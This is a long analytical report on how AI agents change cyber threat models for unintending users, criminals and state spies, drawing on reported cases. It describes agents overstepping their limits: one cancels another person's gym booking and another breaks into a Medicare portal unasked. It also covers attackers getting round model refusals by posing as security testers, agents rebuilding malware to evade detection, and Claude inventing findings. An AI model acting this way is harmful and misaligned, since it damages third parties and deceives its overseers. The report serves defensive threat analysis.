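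Multiplication correctly indicates that this person is not about to attack anyone, while addition helps a provider decide which conversations deserve attention. Guru and colleagues accept that their scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed. The accidental program still deserves attention because its maker might run it out of curiosity or post it online, where someone with worse intentions could find it.

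#### The gym booking

A real but much smaller case was reported in Australia in August 2026. A man named Andrew asked an AI agent to book him a place in one of his gym's popular morning classes. The agent found a flaw in the booking software that let it reserve classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. Android Authority reports that the agent tested the system, found that it could cancel other people's reservations and removed the person at the top of the list, which moved Andrew up to third. The agent then told him exactly what it had done but could not undo it.

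Andrew was not quite an ordinary user either. According to NDTV's *AI assistant hacks gym booking system*, he worked for a company that sells AI products to businesses and was trying out OpenClaw, a popular agent program, with Claude as its model. His professional knowledge did not prevent the problem, and it is hard to see what he should have done differently. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* says that advertisements for agents regularly use bookings as their example, and that it is unlikely anyone would think to tell the agent not to hack anything or remove other customers from a list. His second request was a little more open to misreading than the first, since moving up a waiting list usually means that someone else moves down.

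#### The Medicare portal

The other Australian case involved a government system. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

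The agent found a way to run its commands on the portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted any data, or kept a way back in. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also said there was no evidence of access to personal information, though investigations were continuing. He said the agent had tried different techniques to get the information it was searching for.

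Nobody noticed the breach for weeks. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review that covered billions of training and evaluation runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, 29 days later. It used an address for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff did not see the message until the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and said that it should have handled its response better.

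The case is only partly relevant to ordinary users. The user was OpenAI, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. OpenAI says the access happened during training and evaluation, so no person may have been following the task as it ran. The breach therefore doesn't show how often a commercial agent would do the same for a paying customer. But a student writing an essay on health spending could have set the same task, and nothing about the subject suggests a break-in. The agent went from research to intrusion when the data it was looking for turned out not to be public.

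### What changes in a threat model

A threat model normally starts with someone who wants something from the target. If the user has no hostile intent, it has to start with the task instead, including what the agent is trying to achieve, what it is allowed to touch and what happens when it meets an obstacle. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), which advises the public on cyber security, classed the gym case as a known risk of AI agents. An agent may find a shortcut that technically achieves the goal but conflicts with what the user intended, which researchers call specification gaming. ASD says that ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries make unsafe actions more likely.

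Some of those instructions do not come from the user. Irregular's *Emergent cyber behavior* examines agents that took offensive action nobody had requested, and finds that several had broad freedom to run software and had received motivating or urgent instructions. Designers often write such instructions into an agent to make it more persistent, and a customer who buys the finished product may never see them. The threat model therefore has to include the scaffolding as well as the user.

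The likely targets change too. Criminals choose victims for their money or data, while an agent given a harmless task may break into any system that keeps it from finishing. The Medicare portal held non-sensitive statistics, and the gym had little of value beyond places in a class. An organisation with nothing worth stealing might reasonably worry less about criminals, but it doesn't have the same reason to worry less about agents.

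The number of possible incidents depends on how many tasks people give to agents. Suppose that one task in a million ended in an unauthorised intrusion. A service that handled ten million tasks a day would then cause ten intrusions a day, even if none of its customers were malicious. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the real rate. Most such incidents would probably do less damage than a deliberate attack, because no one is waiting to sell the data or demand a ransom. Some could still be serious, since an agent that misuses a hospital's booking system by mistake can shut it down as effectively as one working for a gang.

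An innocent user also has no reason to hide. Andrew learned what his agent had done from the agent itself, and he could in principle have told the gym the same day. But openness helps only if someone notices what the agent is doing. Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, told Coker that if OpenAI could not see its own agent interfering with another organisation's system as it happened, other organisations should assume they can't either without dedicated monitoring.

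Punishment is also less useful, because the threat of prison can't deter someone who does not know that a crime is taking place. It may not even be clear that there was a crime. After the Medicare breach, Albanese sought urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police. If an ordinary user's agent breaks into a system, the blame could fall on the user, the company that made the model or the company that built the agent around it, and each could say with some justification that it never intended a break-in.

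A provider that looks only for malicious users will miss these cases. ASD advises individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access and have a person review and approve their actions. Narrow access is the most dependable measure for a novice, because it works even when the user doesn't understand what the agent is doing. Approval depends on the user recognising a dangerous step, and the student at the hospital's website would probably approve it. The hospital can't control what access the student gives the agent or which actions the student approves, but it can fix the flaw, which would protect it from the agent whatever the student intended.

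## Criminal groups and lone operators

Criminals who break into computers for money choose their targets based on expected earnings and costs. AI agents have made the technical work much cheaper, but they have done far less to raise the price of stolen data or the ransom a victim can afford. Criminals therefore gain mainly by attacking more victims, including ones that used to be unprofitable to attack.

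### Why cheaper attacks reach new victims

If an intruder spends $1,000 worth of time on each attempt to break into a small online shop and succeeds once in ten tries, each success costs $10,000. A shop whose customer records would sell for $2,000 is safe from this person, because robbing it loses money. If an AI agent costs $10 per attempt and succeeds once in twenty tries, each success costs $200. The shop is then worth robbing for the same records, even though the agent is half as reliable as the person.

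Turning a break-in into money also takes work. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, V the money a successful break-in brings in, m the cost of collecting that money and c the cost of the attempt. An attack pays on average when

p × (V − m) > c

AI agents mostly lower the cost of breaking in. Once that cost is close to zero, almost any target is profitable if the break-in is worth more than the cost of making money from it, and further drops in the price of agents add few new victims. If finding a buyer or negotiating with the victim takes $500 worth of effort, a break-in worth $300 loses money however little the agent costs. Groups that already have buyers therefore have an advantage over newcomers.

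Anthropic similarly concludes from its own cases that autonomous agents reduce the skill and labour a campaign needs but leave the potential payoffs largely unchanged. This, it says, makes marginal targets worth attacking and encourages attackers to run more operations with less attention to each. But payoffs may not stay constant for long. If many more people steal card numbers, the price of each will probably fall, and thieves will need still more victims to earn the same amount.

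In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) call this the industrialisation of offensive capability and expect it to favour attackers in the short term. Defenders' costs are falling too. The paper cites Mozilla, which identified 423 security fixes for Firefox in April 2026, when it was using Claude Mythos Preview, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. But a small shop with its own checkout software usually has no one to run such a search, whereas Mozilla has a security team.

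### The Cairn campaign

The autumn 2026 campaign described earlier, which cost about $50 per breach, provides real numbers for part of this calculation. The attacker used Cairn, a free program that coordinates several AI agents on one problem. The user sets a starting point and a goal, and can add hints along the way. The agents post their findings on a shared board and use them to choose their next steps. Cairn is a general-purpose tool, and its developer has said it was not intended for harmful hacking.

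*Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), by Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge, describes more than 20 Cairn control panels, probably run by criminals, that their operators had left open to anyone on the internet. Fagerland could read the targets, the instructions and the agents' findings. The busiest operation, which ran this campaign, was Chinese-speaking and had 14 of the panels. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story, dates its start to 25 September. The table uses rounded figures for mid-October: 1,200 websites attacked, 100 companies breached and an estimated $5,000 spent on models.

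| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100 ÷ 1,200 | About 8% |
| Model cost per attempt | $5,000 ÷ 1,200 | About $4 |
| Model cost per breach | $5,000 ÷ 100 | About $50 |
| Agents' time on successful attacks | 100 × 23 hours | 2,300 hours |

The last row uses Reuters' figure of around 23 hours for a typical successful intrusion. One person working 40 hours a week would need more than a year to put in 2,300 hours. The agents did it in about three weeks, alongside some 1,100 failed attempts. A skilled person might have been quicker on some sites and would certainly have given up sooner on others, so this comparison doesn't measure the labour saved. Few people would work for days on a shop they would probably fail to break into, but the agents' attempts cost $4 each, which made a success rate of 8% tolerable.

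Some of the work was skilled. In one case the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched for other systems connected to it and got into one after hours of trial and error. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, told Reuters that such solutions were not straightforward to come up with.

The attacker's own instructions on tactics ran to fewer than 100 Chinese characters, but someone had already decided which victims were worth attacking. A typical task covered online shops in four countries, with traffic between 200,000 and 1.5 million, where software had confirmed that a visitor could place an order. The upper limit excludes the largest shops, as one would expect if cheap attacks make mid-sized targets attractive. However, the victims also included big manufacturers such as Deere and Cummins.

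It is not clear whether a lone operator or a criminal group ran this campaign. Reuters describes one hacker, while Snorre Fagerland's report refers to a group. Either is plausible, since one person with a list of shops and enough agents could produce the same activity as a small team.

### What the $50 leaves out

The $50 per breach includes the campaign's failed attempts, because the $5,000 covered every attempt. It excludes the servers, the software that chose and checked the shops, any practice runs before 25 September and the attacker's own time. If all of that took 200 hours of skilled work at $50 an hour, the total would rise to $15,000 and the cost per breach to $150, which is still very cheap.

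The figure also leaves out other people's failures, because it comes from the most prolific of the attackers Fagerland watched. Anyone who set up Cairn, spent $500 and broke into nothing would raise the average cost, but nobody has published that average. Full automation may not always work so well. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found another attacker, a Chinese speaker, whose AI searched for targets and launched attacks without human intervention, but the confirmed damage came from attacks he carried out by hand.

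Less is known about what the attacker earned than about what the attack cost. Reuters could not establish how much data the Cairn attacker had taken. Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, SharkNinja said the breach affected a separate site with product support information, and Cummins said it was investigating a site run by an outside supplier. Companies have reasons to play down a breach, but access to a support site may in fact be worth nothing to a thief. If only one breach in 20 led to something the attacker could sell, each useful breach would have cost $1,000 in model use.

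Fagerland thinks the attacker aimed to keep access to shops and payment systems and make money from it later. The attacker could do that by stealing card details or selling the access to another criminal, but might never do either. In September the security company Gambit documented a separate series of agent-driven break-ins at 25 companies, in which the attackers took at least 600,000 card records. That campaign had more obvious earnings because card records already have a market, while the Cairn attacker still had to turn most of the 100 footholds into something that could be sold.

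The change is real despite these omissions. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told Forlini that agents can run day and night for a fraction of what human attackers cost, and that this fundamentally changes the economics of exploitation. The Cairn figures support him on the cost of breaking in, but they can't show whether the campaign made a profit.

### How criminals divide the work with agents

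Criminals differ widely in how much of an attack they hand over to AI. Aur0ra, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang that began claiming victims in 2026, used an AI agent much like a knowledgeable colleague. The gang accidentally left a server open to the internet, and Gambit recovered 28 chat sessions in which one or more of the gang's hackers worked with Cursor, a commercial coding assistant owned by SpaceX. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, the hackers gave short commands and the agent replied with cheerful technical advice. It refused a handful of times, but the hackers almost always got round the refusals.

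OODA Loop's *Ransomware operator ran Cursor Agent inside ten victim networks* compares the operator to a junior intruder with a senior engineer on call. Gambit's director of threat intelligence, Eyal Sela, estimated that the agent made the hackers 30 to 50% faster. A crew that could break into ten companies in a given period might therefore break into 13 to 15 with the agent. This is a much smaller change than in the Cairn campaign, because a person still had to be present throughout every intrusion.

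Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* reports that Gambit linked the agent to ten victims and that the agent did not always succeed. Reuters confirmed at least seven victims and could not tell how much the agent had contributed to the break-ins. The security company CloudSek found that Aur0ra had claimed at least 20 victims overall, so the gang could evidently work without the agent too.

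Aur0ra's hackers directed each intrusion and carried out the last steps themselves. In one case, the operator used the agent to explore the network and break into more of it, then launched the encryption program by hand, according to Vali Cyber, a security company. The exposed server also held records of negotiations with victims. In another attack, the intruders flooded a company with email, then phoned, posing as its IT support staff. Reuters found at least one of the Cursor victims on the gang's leak site, which usually means that the victim has not paid.

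#### From hotel bookings to AI companies

GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking criminal who tried and failed to reach an unreleased Claude model, delegated more. This person had been breaking into hotel booking and financial technology platforms. They took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, either from the victim or from a buyer. Anthropic does not report a payment.

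GTG-50020 then turned to the AI industry. The group tricked one AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing its keys to several providers' models, then tried similar methods on roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. Finding the first way in may have been hard, but the later attacks needed only slight changes. If the discovery cost, say, $3,000 worth of work, that would be $100 per target across 30 targets. Attackers could also reuse methods this way before AI, but a person had to adapt them to each new company. Agents now do much of that work.

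In one of GTG-50020's set-ups, the criminal wrote a file defining the scope of each attack. Agents worked on the target in parallel, and the system retested their findings before adding them to a report and moving on. In another set-up, agents attacked live systems without supervision. The criminal still decided to change industries, chose the companies, named the price and set the final goal.

#### The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

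The suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters delegated even more to AI. Anthropic tracks them together as GTG-50014, although each seems to have used their own tools and methods. One French-speaking affiliate used software to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Bulk searches like this predate today's AI agents, but agents can also work out what is in an unfamiliar system once a key opens it. Anthropic says that the affiliates often did not understand the systems they had entered and left the details to the AI.

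AI-enabled intrusions can be very quick. One went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The affiliate also copied login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Many of those customers might previously have been too small to be worth attacking individually, but they became victims because they shared a supplier.

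The affiliates set the general goals, such as finding a use for a credential or collecting a certain kind of data. They also handled the money, which they made in several ways. After taking more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, the operators posted it on a public website to press the company for a ransom. The French-speaking affiliate ran an online shop for stolen card details that included a map of the cardholders' addresses. Another claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that they had also broken into and extorted.

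In the inequality above, m was low for these people. They already had a storefront, a reputation that made their threats credible and some practice at extortion, so an extra stolen database was worth more to them than to someone starting out. The Cairn attacker may have had similar outlets, but nothing on the panels proved it.

### JadePuffer and the lost key

In July 2026 Sysdig reported what it considered the first ransomware operation run entirely by a language model. Sysdig named the operator JadePuffer. The agent broke into a server used for building AI applications, searched it for credentials and then attacked its real target, a separate database server. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It later deleted whole databases.

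Clark (2026), who directs threat research at Sysdig, gives several reasons in *JADEPUFFER* for thinking that a model was in charge of the attack. The attack code contained notes explaining each step, including which databases offered the best return, and people rarely write such notes in code they will use once. When a login failed, the agent diagnosed the cause and issued a working correction 31 seconds later. It also responded to ordinary written text placed on the server in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text. Together these are strong evidence that a model carried out the intrusion, but weaker evidence about who planned it, because Clark could not see the agent's instructions.

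He later clarified that a person had set up the infrastructure, obtained the initial credentials and chosen the victim, according to ITPro's *It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*. "Entirely" therefore applies to the intrusion, not the whole crime. Expel's *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)* (2026) reports that Aaron Walton of the security company thought the person behind it looked distinctly unskilled.

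The end of the attack supports Walton's view. The ransom note implied that the victim could recover the records by paying, but the agent had created a random encryption key, displayed it once and neither stored it nor sent it anywhere, so payment could not have restored them. The payment address is a standard example in Bitcoin's technical documentation, which a model could have reproduced from its training data. But it is also a working address that has received about 46 bitcoin over the years, and Clark could not rule out that the operator controlled it.

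JadePuffer thus managed the easy part of extortion but failed at the part that earns money, and the victim still lost the data. An experienced gang keeps its decryption keys safe because future victims will pay only if they believe that paying will recover their data. If many careless operators destroy data they cannot restore, victims may become less willing to pay anybody, which would reduce V for the professionals as well. In the meantime, attackers who earn nothing could still do organisations considerable damage.

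### How far one person can go

The strongest public evidence of what one person can do with AI comes from a French-speaking hacktivist whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029. In the spring of 2026, this person attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, along with their software suppliers. Anthropic found that the hacktivist tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14 of them.

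That is about four times the success rate of the Cairn campaign, but the two rates are not closely comparable. The Cairn agents worked through a long list of shops, any of which would do, whereas GTG-50029 had a short list of organisations with a political connection and had reason to keep trying each one. An attacker who cares about a particular victim can justify spending far more than $4 on it.

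The campaign involved several kinds of work that a team would normally divide up. GTG-50029 used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in widely used website software, and the attack succeeded against at least four sites. Their agents took about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. They altered one victim's backups so that restoring them would bring the infection back. In their search for a media outlet's editorial staff, they planted code there that profiled the browsers of thousands of readers.

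The stolen material totaled between 12 and 26 gigabytes and included donor records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and student applications, some from minors. GTG-50029 combined it with tens of millions of rows from older leaks and built a search engine that let anyone search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement. Anthropic says one person created the whole platform, and that a year earlier such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators. The second claim is plausible given the range of work, but nobody can check it by rerunning the campaign without AI.

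A hacker who broke into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026 also worked alone. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* reports that the hacker gave 1,088 instructions over 34 sessions, which produced 5,317 commands, or about five per instruction. The hacker gave an average of 32 instructions per session, so they were at the keyboard for much of the time. One person can therefore do a team's work while still supervising the agents.

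These two cases are better evidence about breaking in than about running a criminal business. GTG-50029 wanted to expose people and could do that by publishing the files, so they needed no buyer, no negotiator and no way to launder a ransom. A thief seeking money from the same 14 victims would have had to value 14 sets of data and find someone to pay for each. One person with AI agents can apparently manage the intrusions, but it is less certain that one person can also sell all the stolen data, unless they sell it at a low price to a group that specialises in reselling it.

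### Differences from the ordinary user

GTG-50029 and the curious student from the earlier sections might both start with a commercial model, but they would use it very differently. The table compares them with the criminals above. Its entries for the ordinary user are judgements about the typical case.

| | Ordinary user | GTG-50029 | Criminals in the cases above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Usually stops after a refusal, a ban or a dull evening | Ran a campaign for a month and prepared ways to return | Keep attacking the same victims, or take a method to a new industry |
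| Scaffolding | Supplied by the agent's maker | Public attack software combined with their own tools | From an ordinary coding assistant to custom systems with many agents |
| Use for the results | None planned | Publication, which needs no buyer | Extortion, card shops and resale, though JadePuffer had no reliable way to collect |
| Awareness of being watched | Little; the account is in their own name | Hid among other customers' traffic and published anonymously | Uneven; several left their own servers open |

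AI narrows some of these differences more than others. Anyone can now download scaffolding that attackers once had to build themselves, and an agent that keeps trying for 23 hours can make up for a user's lack of persistence. But the user still has to want to continue after the first victim or the first ban. An ordinary user who collects attack software, replaces lost accounts and looks for new targets has become a lone operator, whatever their training.

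Agents help less with selling the results, as the OALABS case suggested. ShinyHunters' affiliates did not depend on agents for this because they already had a place to sell and a known name.

Happe and colleagues point out that asking a person to approve an agent's actions can prevent accidents but cannot stop deliberate harm, because a malicious user will approve the attack. For example, a warning that the next step could stop a hospital's booking system would encourage a ransom gang to approve it.

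How aware criminals are of being watched is the hardest difference to judge, because researchers mostly find the careless ones, as they did in the OALABS case. The Cairn panels and Aur0ra's chats were discovered through exposed servers, and one ShinyHunters affiliate revealed the address of a machine used in the attacks. A gang careful enough to avoid such investigations might also be better at getting paid.

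## State operators

A state intelligence service steals information for its government to use rather than to make money, so it can spend months on a target that would never earn a criminal anything. AI agents can now do much of the technical work of espionage, but the state still has to provide the motive and the organisation.

### What a state brings

The intelligence service in the hospital example wants one minister's file because other officials have asked about the minister's health. It has little use for other patients' records and will not switch to a hospital that is easier to break into. Officials' questions determine whom a service attacks and what it looks for once inside, and they can stay the same for years. Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch*, from July 2026, says the objectives of Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group, rarely change. The American and British governments attribute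 the group to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

An intelligence service can also compare what it steals with what it already knows. The parts list of a military drone is of little use to most thieves, but an army that has captured several of those drones may learn from the list which supplier to target next.

Maintaining access to a network for a long time also costs money. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* reports that a group Google tracks as UNC6508 and links to China kept its access to some research networks for more than a year. An AI agent can run that long too, but someone has to pay for it and accept that most weeks will produce nothing useful. A criminal with the same access would probably have sold it much sooner.

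People who attack foreign targets for their own government seldom have to fear arrest at home, so they can work from an office, recruit graduates and keep the same job for a decade. A foreign indictment may prevent them from travelling but rarely ends their work. No AI model provides this protection from arrest, and a commercial account can weaken it by leaving a record with a foreign company. A state can avoid that record by buying the equipment to run large open-weight models privately, which most lone operators could not afford.

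### What AI adds

Agents let each of a service's trained people work on several targets at once. They also speed up the rebuilding of attack tools. Spies often write their own, which work until security companies learn to recognise them. If a programmer needs a week to rewrite a detected tool and an agent needs an hour, a new detection that used to cost the attackers a week now costs them an hour. (These numbers are invented.)

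AI agents suit the search for software flaws because most of the work is tedious and finds nothing. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that the North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive requests to a model to analyse known flaws and test attack code for them. Google thinks it would be impractical for the group to manage so many attacks without AI.

Finally, AI can help state operators read what they steal. If an intelligence service stole a mailbox of 50,000 messages, an analyst who spent one minute on each would need 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks. A model could sort the messages by topic within a day and translate the promising ones, but it might also discard an important message without anyone knowing.

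*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a paper from the American policy institute CSIS, argues that AI has only refined what states such as Russia and China could already do. It expects the largest gains to go to moderately resourced attackers, including North Korea, who know enough to check a model's work but used to lack the staff to move quickly. One of its examples is Russian malware with a built-in connection to an AI model, which the security company CrowdStrike judged no more effective than earlier malware. This is a fair account of what a single attack can do. But AI is more than a refinement if it lets an intelligence service run ten familiar attacks for the price of one, because the service can then spy on nine more ministries.

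### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. Over the next ten days Anthropic traced the operation, banned accounts and warned victims. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and published its account in November.

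The operators had built scaffolding that divided each attack into small technical jobs and passed them to separate copies of the agent. Each job looked routine by itself, and the agent did not see the whole campaign. Like the OALABS attacker, the operators claimed to be doing legitimate security testing. Their sustained activity eventually exposed them. At its busiest, the system carried out several operations per second, far more than people could have typed.

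People made the main decisions, as the table shows.

| Stage | What Claude did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing victims | Very little | Which organisations to attack |
| Finding a way in | Mapped systems, looked for flaws, wrote and tested attack code | Whether to go from looking to attacking |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and worked out what each one opened | Whether to use them, especially on sensitive systems |
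| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | What to take and what to keep |

Claude also wrote detailed notes throughout, which allowed one operator to take over from another. Anthropic found signs that the group passed its lasting access to other teams once it had achieved the goals of the first intrusions.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. It bases this on the speed, number and pattern of the requests, but does not publish the calculation. If the estimate is taken literally, the same staff could handle five to ten times as much work as without AI. One example in the report suggests an even larger effect. Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work. At that ratio, one person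 could supervise 24 to 30 such attacks at once, nearly the whole campaign.

The real gain was probably smaller, because some of Claude's work was worthless. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check every result, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Invented data may be a bigger problem for spies than for thieves, because a false password fails the first time someone tries it, while a false claim in a summary of stolen documents could reach a minister before anyone questions it.

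### The dispute over GTG-1002

Many security researchers were unconvinced. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects their objections. Some said agents could not yet complete long tasks without human input, and automated attacks little better than decades-old hacking tools did. The group had used common open-source tools that defenders already had protection against, and had succeeded against only a few of its targets. Anthropic had not named the victims or explained how it detected the attacks and connected them with China. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said the country does not support hacking.

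Anthropic also had an interest in the story. The month before, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had accused the company of spreading fear to shape regulation in its favour.

Later cases show that AI agents can carry out cyberattacks on their own. In February 2026, Google saw attackers only beginning to take an interest in agents. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that by September Google had still not seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets. Two months later, it had. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that looked for flaws, wrote attacks and carried them out with no person involved at any stage. The stolen data suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not name a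 group or a state.

That attack doesn't prove that Anthropic described GTG-1002 correctly, but it removes the main reason for thinking the account impossible. The two companies' claims to a "first" don't conflict either, because GTG-1002 kept people involved in every important decision and the system Google found did not.

The researchers were right that the group relied on standard tools. Anthropic acknowledged this in its own report and wrote that the group put its effort into connecting them. The Cairn attacker later broke into about 100 companies with free software, so an attacker's reliance on ordinary tools is no longer very reassuring.

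The low success rate is harder to interpret. If "a handful" means four, GTG-1002 got into about 13% of its targets, compared with 8% for Cairn and a third for the hacktivist GTG-50029. But the share of successful break-ins is a worse measure for spies than for criminals, because spies care more about which targets they get into. Anthropic says the confirmed victims included major technology companies and government agencies, and access to one important ministry could make the operation worthwhile even if the other 29 attempts failed.

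The attribution to China has not been publicly proven, and no later case tests it. If anything, the method is now weaker evidence of state involvement, since Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had spread to every type of actor the company investigated.

### GTG-20006 and the rebuilt tools

The evidence of state involvement is stronger for GTG-20006. Anthropic found that the group's activity matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard. It identified more than 20 targeted organisations, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies, think tanks and defence companies. Most were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

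The group's choices look like those of an intelligence service seeking specific information. It copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. A ransom gang would probably have stopped at the theft and demanded payment, but this group spent several days taking the system apart with Claude's help. From this it learned how the product worked, which parts it used, who supplied them and what the company planned to release next.

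In another part of the campaign, the group broke into at least three companies that run hotel guest Wi-Fi and redirected guests' connections to its own servers, which offered them malware disguised as updates. It combined hotel guest records with data from people's devices to decide whom to pursue further, and was particularly interested in Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. The group also took over messaging accounts, including those of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials, and copied conversations.

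The group used AI at every stage, from researching targets to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The most unusual use was maintaining malware. Agents monitored whether security products had begun to recognise the group's tools. When a product detected a tool, the agents altered, rebuilt and retested the tool until it was no longer detected. People intervened mainly to improve the instructions for these routines.

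Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden of detection back onto defenders, "at least in theory". The caution is sensible, because a tool that passes one product's checks may still behave suspiciously on a victim's network, and rebuilding it does not change what the attacker has to do there. Repeated rebuilding threatens defences that recognise known files more than those that look for unusual behaviour.

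Microsoft also investigated the hotel campaign. It attributes the activity to Storm-2945, which it considers part of Midnight Blizzard, because the techniques, the handling of stolen email and the choice of victims resemble the group's earlier operations. It says AI supported "a significant portion" of the work. It also saw the attackers change their main malware rapidly, which fits Anthropic's account of the rebuilding. Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their help, so the two accounts are only partly independent. But Microsoft could examine the malware and the affected networks, which Anthropic could not do from Claude's records alone. Another security company, ReliaQuest, had described part of the hotel activity a week earlier.

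Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that Anthropic also published technical traces of the group's activity that other defenders can search for. Researchers had complained about missing detail in the GTG-1002 case, and publishing these traces answers that complaint for this case.

### GTG-10007 and the students

GTG-10007 is much harder to classify. Anthropic describes it as a sustained espionage operation by Chinese speakers who probably live in Changsha, Hunan. Two of them were computing undergraduates. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive operations job at QiAnXin, another Chinese security company.

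The group targeted about fifty organisations. It took student data from an education-technology company, gained access to a retailer's live systems and obtained citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. At the same time, 13 agents collected public material on a schedule, including American military and government contract notices, and another program summarised and scored the results in the style of an intelligence report.

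Its most professional work was the search for new flaws. Agents took apart the software of security products and network equipment, proposed possible weaknesses, wrote attacks and tested them on copies in the group's own laboratory. The agents kept working while the operators were away. One line of this research produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month, all previously unknown. Some may not have been real, since Claude had often exaggerated when working for GTG-1002, but the group confirmed several flaws in a major security product by testing them.

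A few years ago, parallel teams, round-the-clock research and a private stock of attacks would have suggested that an attacker worked for a government, but some of the people who have these capabilities now may be students.

The group's targets are mixed evidence of state involvement. Foreign ministries and American military contracts interest a state much more than they interest a thief. But the group's hands-on intrusions were all against victims in China, even though its automated work had targets around the world. A Chinese intelligence service could get much of a domestic company's data by asking for it, so these intrusions may have been practice or a way to make money. They were also risky, because a group that breaks into companies in its own country can easily lose any protection its government gives it.

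Whether GTG-10007 was a state operator depends on who asked for the work and who received the results, and Anthropic does not name a sponsor. The students may have worked for a contractor, collected flaws in the hope of selling them to one, or been preparing for the job market. A student could also move from one arrangement to another, selling a valuable flaw and becoming a salaried state operator within months, while doing the same technical work throughout.

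The blurring matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to impose sanctions, but less to a victim, who has to repair the same systems whoever attacked them. CSIS warns that AI makes attribution even harder by removing the habits of language and coding that analysts use to identify attackers. In this case the provider, Anthropic, probably knew far more about the operators than their victims did, since it could identify two of them as students.

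### Cases from Google and Microsoft

Google's reports are a useful check because they draw on the work of Mandiant, its incident-response business, as well as on use of its Gemini models. Mandiant's investigators work inside the networks of attacked organisations, so they can find uses of AI that no model provider has recorded. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) summarises the September findings by country. The table adds cases from Google's May report.

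| Suspected link | What the AI did | How far it went | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Agents looked for weaknesses at a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security platform | Used against real organisations | Google |
| China (APT27) | Helped write software to manage a network that hides where attacks come from | Speeded up development | Google |
| China | Helped design a system to do the early work of an intrusion by itself | The group was still trying to build it when Google disabled its accounts | SiliconANGLE |
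| Russia | Wrote harmless filler code to disguise malware | Used against Ukrainian organisations | Google |
| Russia (UNC5792) | Searched Telegram channels for information of interest to the authorities | Experimental | Mitchell |
| Iran | Drafted propaganda and helped create false identities | Saved time, with no major leap in results | Mitchell |

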